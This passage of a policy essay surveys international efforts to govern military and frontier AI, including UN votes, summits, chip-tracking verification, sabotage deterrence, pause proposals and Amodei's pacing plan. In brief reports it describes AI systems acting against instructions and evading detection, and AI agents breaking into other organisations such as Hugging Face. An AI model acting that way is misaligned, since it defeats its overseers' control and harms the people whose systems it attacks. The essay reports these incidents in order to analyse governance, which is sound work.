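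By voting against a text on this subject, the United States, Britain and France still gave Chinese planners a little less reason to trust their promises. That trust matters because, as the National Security Commission on AI argued in 2021, nuclear declarations could make rivals less afraid of one another.

### Washington against a role for the UN

Rules on autonomous weapons still have broad support, though not from the United States. In October 2026 another resolution won 163 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in debates that month the European Union insisted on human control, and the United States replied that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence", meaning AI in general, in the military domain.

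The United States also opposed a UN effort to study AI. In February 2026, only it and Paraguay voted against a 40-member scientific panel on AI's impacts and risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Washington may have objected to the UN's role rather than to the science, but the vote counts against it on the second of the four tests, whether a government has studied the danger.

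European support for UN involvement also has limits, since a government can want rules for autonomous weapons without wanting the UN to take a larger part in governing other AI. On 25 November 2026 a different committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* reports that both the European Union and the United States objected.

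### An American declaration and three summits

Under Biden, the United States preferred commitments it could write itself and other countries could join one by one. In February 2023 it published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, then revised it and opened it to other countries that November. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia, but not China, Russia or India.

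These governments promised to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon's rules already required most of this, so the promises required little change from the United States. They could make more difference to a smaller country with no such rules. The declaration has no inspections or penalties, and the version that countries endorsed leaves out the first draft's sentence about human control of nuclear weapons.

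The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in the same week that the United States published its first draft. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a "call to action" recognising that a country could fall behind militarily if it adopted AI too slowly, and could cause unintended harm if it adopted AI before testing it properly. Few international texts state both risks so plainly, but this one leaves out that countries are more tempted to rush when a rival is moving quickly.

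At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action". The leading Western governments signed, but China did not. The blueprint restored the promise of human control over actions that inform or carry out nuclear decisions. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower promise that covers only the decision itself.

The United States joined China in not signing at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, among them Britain, France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters. They endorsed 20 principles, such as keeping people responsible for AI weapons, having clear chains of command, assessing risks and testing thoroughly. Some delegates told Reuters that poor relations between Washington and its European allies had made agreement harder.

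Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty there as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. He thought that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to agree on its responsible use. This was one of the clearest descriptions of the security dilemma by a serving NATO defence minister, and he did not propose that the Netherlands slow down.

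The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The Security Council and a new body in Shanghai

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He warned that no country could contain the risks of frontier AI on its own, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for international safety standards.

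The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

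Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. In the reported speeches, Western ministers expressed concern about the speed of AI development and the companies involved, but did not blame competition between governments. The meeting created no new obligations.

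China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. It aims to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab48 reported that the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No Western government appears in the published lists.

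Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, so it is formally more binding than anything the Western-led summits produced. But its stated aims do not include limits on military AI or on training large models. Western governments had reasons to stay out of a body based in China and co-founded by Russia. However, if the United States stays out of this organisation and China stays out of American-led declarations, each country will have rules that its main rival never accepted.

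### Do voluntary promises change what states do?

| Measure | Who withheld support | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| CCW mandate, 2026 | Nobody, since members decide by consensus | Experts must work on a text for two more years |
| General Assembly resolutions | The United States in 2025; Britain and France on nuclear command | Nothing in law for states |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | China, Russia, India | Nothing in law, but endorsers promise testing, legal reviews and a way to switch systems off |
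| The Hague summit, 2023 | Russia, which was not invited | Nothing in law |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | China | Nothing in law |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | The United States, China | Nothing in law |
| Security Council meeting, 2026 | No text to sign | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Western governments | Members set up an organisation, with no announced limits on AI |

Defenders of voluntary promises argue that states rarely accept a binding rule before they are used to the idea behind it. The promise about nuclear weapons supports this argument. Three Western powers made it in 2022, 61 countries repeated it in Seoul, and China then accepted part of it. China may have had its own reasons, but the earlier statements at least gave both sides wording to build on. Promises can also affect routine work, because an officer who wants another month of testing can cite a commitment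 the government has made to its allies.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, finds that international efforts on the subject grew in breadth and depth during 2025. More countries now take part, and they discuss more than autonomous weapons.

Critics reply that a voluntary promise lets a government recognise a danger without giving anything up to reduce it. Support does tend to shrink as commitments become more demanding. In 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, but only about 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft text. The decline in signatures at the summits fits this pattern, although the quarrel between Washington and its allies also played a part.

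American behaviour since 2025 is stronger evidence for the critics. Under the Political Declaration, the United States promised to test military AI throughout its life cycle. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy still put speed ahead of testing, and no other country could formally object. The strategy shows how little the promise restrained him, though it may not break the declaration, whose loose wording allows a lot of haste.

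Voluntary promises probably work best when armed forces already want to do what they promise, as with keeping nuclear weapons under human control. They are more likely to break a promise to test a new drone thoroughly, because generals may want to deploy it before the enemy deploys a similar one.

A binding treaty would be a better test of Western governments. If Russia still refuses one when the CCW mandate ends in 2028, Britain, France and Germany will have to decide whether to accept limits that it rejects.

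## What other measures have been proposed to slow or stabilise the race?

Proposals for managing the race range from a hotline between governments to a treaty banning superintelligence. The more modest ones are meant to keep governments from misreading each other and would not change the pace of development. The more demanding ones would slow both sides down. A government that slows down will want to know that its rival has done the same, so much of the debate is about inspection.

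### Confidence-building measures

Many of the less demanding proposals come from a 2023 workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held for people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe the suggestions in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The participants favoured confidence-building measures because a few countries can start them without a treaty, change them as the technology changes and drop them if they fail. They also thought most governments had not fully grappled with military AI, and named Britain's 2023 foreign policy review as an exception.

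One proposed measure was a crisis hotline, and the United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. One difficulty is that the caller may not know what happened. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's Aegis combat system misidentified the plane. The commander of another American ship nearby correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and said nothing. After a similar accident with AI, a government might need days to learn whether a person or a machine had made the mistake.

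Governments and companies could also share reports of accidents and near misses, as airlines do. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. Shoker and colleagues could not settle what should count as an incident. They distinguish a model's unexpected new ability, such as designing a dangerous chemical, from large-scale misuse of a model that works as intended. A company or army that reports a fault exposes a weakness. Other industries handle this by sending anonymous reports to a trusted third party, but anonymity would be hard to keep when only a few organisations build frontier models.

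The workshop's other measures would give outsiders a better idea of what a system can do and how people use it:

- **System cards** describe a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of its tests. Military versions would also cover the danger of operators trusting it too much. A rival could exaggerate or understate what its model can do, and outsiders often cannot check.
- **Provenance marks** show where a piece of content came from. They might have helped in March 2022, when a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. People can remove some marks just by compressing an image, and states that value deniability will not want them. But a government can start marking its own diplomatic messages without waiting for anybody else.
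- **Red-teaming exercises**, in which people attack a system to find its faults, could bring countries together. NATO's cyber-defence centre already runs a yearly exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Rival officials could also rehearse a crisis around a table.
- **Shared datasets** would help developers test whether their models refuse dangerous requests, for example about chemical weapons. Export laws restrict some of the most relevant information.

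Governments could also publish their procedures, including who must approve a worrying system. Shoker and colleagues give the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 some credit for doing this. They argue that rivals can share such procedures because safety research is partly separate from research that makes models more capable. The two still overlap because a more reliable drone is also a better weapon.

More recent proposals build on the talks between Washington and Beijing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, wanted them to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggested that governments tell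 each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do.

None of these measures makes anyone slow down, which is the main complaint against them. They could still prevent a war that neither side wants. They could also support restraint, but only if the race is a trust dilemma.

### Counting chips and data centres

Most proposals for binding limits rely on computing power. Nobody can count copies of a program, but the chips that train frontier models are physical, expensive and hard to make. A system of checks could work in five steps:

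1. **Count the chips at the factory.** Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves.
2. **Follow them.** Owners would report sales, and the chips would help to confirm their own location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A chip that answers within four thousandths of a second must therefore be within 600 kilometres.
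3. **Find the data centres.** Governments would exchange lists of sites and compare them with satellite images and records of electricity use.
4. **Visit them.** Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register.
5. **Check what the chips are doing.** Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training to test whether the developer had described it truthfully.

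Governments could begin some of these measures without an agreement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, has urged Washington to require location checks on advanced chips, mainly to stop smuggling. The last two steps would need China's consent, and American companies would also have to let inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

The difficulty grows as training becomes more efficient. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. The table shows how long a group of chips would take to train a model that needs 10^25 calculations, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The second column illustrates the effect of better methods, assuming they cut the calculations needed for an equally capable model by two-thirds each year.

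| | With today's methods | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 29 days | 3 days |
| 750 chips | 386 days | 43 days |

A data centre with 10,000 chips is fairly easy to find, but one with 750 is harder to spot because it uses about a megawatt of electricity, as many ordinary factories do. To keep a limit on computing power meaningful, governments would have to lower it repeatedly and inspect ever smaller sites. A developer could also split training between sites, improve a finished model with little extra computing, or copy the abilities of another developer's model. Shoker and colleagues concluded that controls on hardware alone would probably not prevent misuse.

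The reply is that inspectors only have to find projects large enough to overtake the others, not every chip, and the leading projects still use enormous numbers of chips. This gives governments an incentive to start early. *The Closing Window* argues that many of the changes that would end governments' ability to restrain AI are difficult or impossible to reverse. It recommends tracking hardware now and keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, without halting AI development. American export controls keep chips where Washington can count them, but they also encourage China to build a separate industry whose chips only Chinese officials could count.

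### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Nuclear weapons inspectors had a similar problem. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads and could tell the two missiles apart with little disruption.

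No comparable instrument can tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Counting chips is a substitute, but it measures a project's size rather than its danger.

Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023, all of which make AI arms control harder: private companies lead AI development, the product is digital, and it may change completely while diplomats are still negotiating. They add that it may be too early for AI arms control anyway, because countries are still working out what role AI should play in their national security. Instead, they suggest confidence-building measures, another tool from the Cold War.

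In their history of the Cold War, American policy at first aimed to lock in a lead in nuclear weapons. Arms control began only after most of that lead had gone and the continuing build-up had made both sides' deterrents unstable. If AI follows the same course, the United States may not want a serious agreement until it has lost much of the advantage that would help it negotiate one. Agreements can also lapse, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026.

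### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats more than inspections. It describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), which it compares to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and end with missile strikes on data centres.

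The threat is meant to prevent both a rival's dominance and a reckless rush that ends in loss of control. It does not depend on a treaty or trust. CAIS, which Hendrycks founded, recommended that the Trump administration build its AI policy on the strategy's three pillars: deterrence, competitiveness and keeping advanced chips out of the wrong hands.

Critics think MAIM would be unstable. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can see missiles coming and can be nearly certain of hitting back. Sabotage works only if a rival notices the project in time, decides to attack and then succeeds. If the chances of these three steps were 70, 60 and 80 per cent, the project would be stopped only about a third of the time. A government that sees superintelligence as the ultimate prize may accept those odds.

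The threat of sabotage may also push governments to hide or bury their data centres, or to rush through the period when an attack could still set them back. Secrecy would make the chip counts described above harder, and deterrence was supposed to reduce the danger of haste. Nobody knows what would trigger an attack, either. Unlike a nuclear launch, a dangerous training run may look much like a commercial one, so a nervous government could attack a harmless project and start a war.

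Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that the threat already exists, because powerful states can sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not anybody calls it a strategy. They want states to make the threat predictable by declaring which projects they would not tolerate and building data centres away from cities. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but it weakens their claim to have avoided the need for agreement. A declared limit deters only if both governments understand it the same way, which would probably require them to talk to each other.

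### A joint international project

Rivals would have less reason to race if they built the most advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop such AI, while governments stopped comparable work elsewhere. With fewer competitors, developers would also be more cautious, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

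Rivals have run large scientific projects together before. China, Russia, the United States and the EU are all members of ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France, but no member expects it to give them power over the others. The 1946 attempt to share nuclear technology is a closer parallel to AI. The United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

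A joint AI project would face the same dispute over who gives something up first. It would still need inspections to verify that no member was running a secret project. Success would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled the consortium might control the most powerful technology in the world. Supporters answer that governments inside the project could watch one another, a check that would be missing if one company or country controlled the technology.

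In February 2025 the European Commission also compared its plan for large AI computing centres to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. But that plan was meant to help Europe catch up, which would add a competitor rather than merge the existing ones.

### International red lines

A red line bans a particular use or behaviour of AI without otherwise restricting competition. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Western and Chinese scientists proposed several, including bans on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and on AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and former officials asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but governments have not done so.

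*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that, as one possible first step towards a treaty, the United States and China could promise never to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. This would build on their 2024 promise about nuclear weapons.

States agree most easily on red lines that none of them wants to cross, but those red lines restrain them least. Red lines are also easier to declare than to enforce. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from making biological weapons but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. Defenders can point out that even a ban without inspectors gives scientists grounds to refuse the work or expose it. It also gives governments a shared definition of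 what is intolerable, which sabotage does not provide.

### A conditional pause or a treaty

Some proposals would stop the race to superintelligence, at least for a time. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a pause in the United States, then seek agreement abroad.

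*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty centred on the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban some research. The process could begin with a joint declaration and exchanges of information, then gradually bring in other countries. The research ban is meant to stop people from using more efficient methods to get round the limit on computing power. It would be very hard to police, because a researcher can have an important idea without a data centre.

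In June 2026, two months before its models' break-ins became widely known, Anthropic called for a less drastic measure. According to Quartz (2026), the company wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The company acknowledged that a pause would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.

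The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* objects that there is too little time to build such a system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, began work in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bomb. Supporters of a treaty can accept this and conclude that governments should start preparing inspections before they decide whether to pause.

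A treaty would still have serious drawbacks. A long pause would delay useful medicines and software and give up the American lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and authorities could abuse their power to monitor computing. A government should accept these drawbacks only if it thinks the chance of losing control of AI is substantial, so disbelief in superintelligence is a major obstacle to a treaty.

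### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

By September 2026 Dario Amodei was asking for a slowdown, but not a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines "pacing" as companies taking enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirming it. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and launch cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could use extra time well.

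His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside specialists would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They would check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, since competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law.
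3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. He also proposed legislation, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

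Critics object to Amodei's plan on several grounds. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists complaints about a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown. The complaints, which also apply to Amodei, are that the companies want rules that suit them, are naive about China, and could stop without asking Washington. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes call for a UN process on verification rather than one that begins with a single group of countries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

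China's objection is the most damaging one to the third step. Amodei wants China to slow down while the United States keeps its lead and its chip controls. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

The earlier example of two bitter rivals shows why a weaker state might refuse an agreement to be cautious. Suppose the agreement gave it only a 20 per cent chance of winning, while racing gave it an even chance. The agreement would be worth 0.34 to it and racing 0.45, even though racing is five times as likely to end in catastrophe. It would need about a one-in-three chance of winning to prefer the agreement. If the two were only mild rivals, the same agreement would be worth 0.80 and racing 0.675, so it would accept. Washington may therefore have to offer China something besides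 safety, such as access to some chips or models, or find ways to make coming second less frightening.

### Small agreements at the United Nations

Eleven days after his first essay, Amodei presented a more modest programme to the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, reported that this was the council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Roytburg, governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global system for alerting one another to dangerous incidents.

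Governments that had worked together on a small agreement would find a larger one easier. But both countries could respect a ban on AI-made bioweapons while racing as fast as before, because the ban deals with misuse. It would help with the race mainly if governments could later use its methods of checking compliance, such as common tests for models, in a harder agreement.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the council for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Roytburg points out that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race. But a short pause after an embarrassing accident is a much smaller sacrifice than a long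 one while a rival catches up.

Roytburg also notes that only a few rich companies could easily afford the testing and verification that Amodei and Altman want. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the council that the greatest danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, rather than powerful AI itself, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models prevented his staff from using those models in defence, so they used an open Chinese model. Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny other countries technology.

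Governments could answer part of this objection by applying the strictest rules only to the largest training runs, as the EU does, and by paying for independent testers. That would spare small companies, but it would not help a country that wants to build a frontier model and must meet conditions set by the leading countries.

Two days before the council met, 22 leaders had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway initiated. The signatories included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states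 together when AI crosses certain thresholds. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the IAEA, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

This is the most ambitious proposal that a large group of Western governments has endorsed. It is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it neither creates an agency nor defines the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, the American adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." That is a reason to be cautious about detailed rules, but also to let evaluators and inspectors find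 out more.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. No Western government appears to have endorsed a mutual limit on frontier AI, and most of the support in the table below is for measures that would let development continue at its current speed.

| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Needs Chinese consent? | Needs verification? | Western governments that have endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
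| Hotlines and shared incident reports | An accident that looks like an attack | Yes, to work between the main rivals | Little | The United States, for its channel with China; Germany, Canada, Australia and others, for shared reports |
| System cards and outside testing | Unreliable or uncontrolled systems | No, but it would help | Some | Germany, Canada, Australia and others, for outside testing |
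| Provenance marks | Faked messages in a crisis | No | Little | The EU, for civilian AI |
| Mutual limits on computing power | Loss of control, secret projects | Yes | Yes, through chips and data centres | None |
| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival's dominance, a reckless rush | No | No inspections, but very good intelligence | None publicly |
| Joint project with China | The race itself | Yes | Yes, to rule out secret projects | None |
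| Red lines | Particular uses, such as bioweapons | Yes, to bind the main rivals | Depends on the line | The United States, Britain and France, for nuclear decisions |
| Conditional pause or treaty on superintelligence | Loss of control | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Skipped testing, loss of control | Only for the third step | Yes, beginning inside companies | The White House, for steps similar to embedded evaluators |
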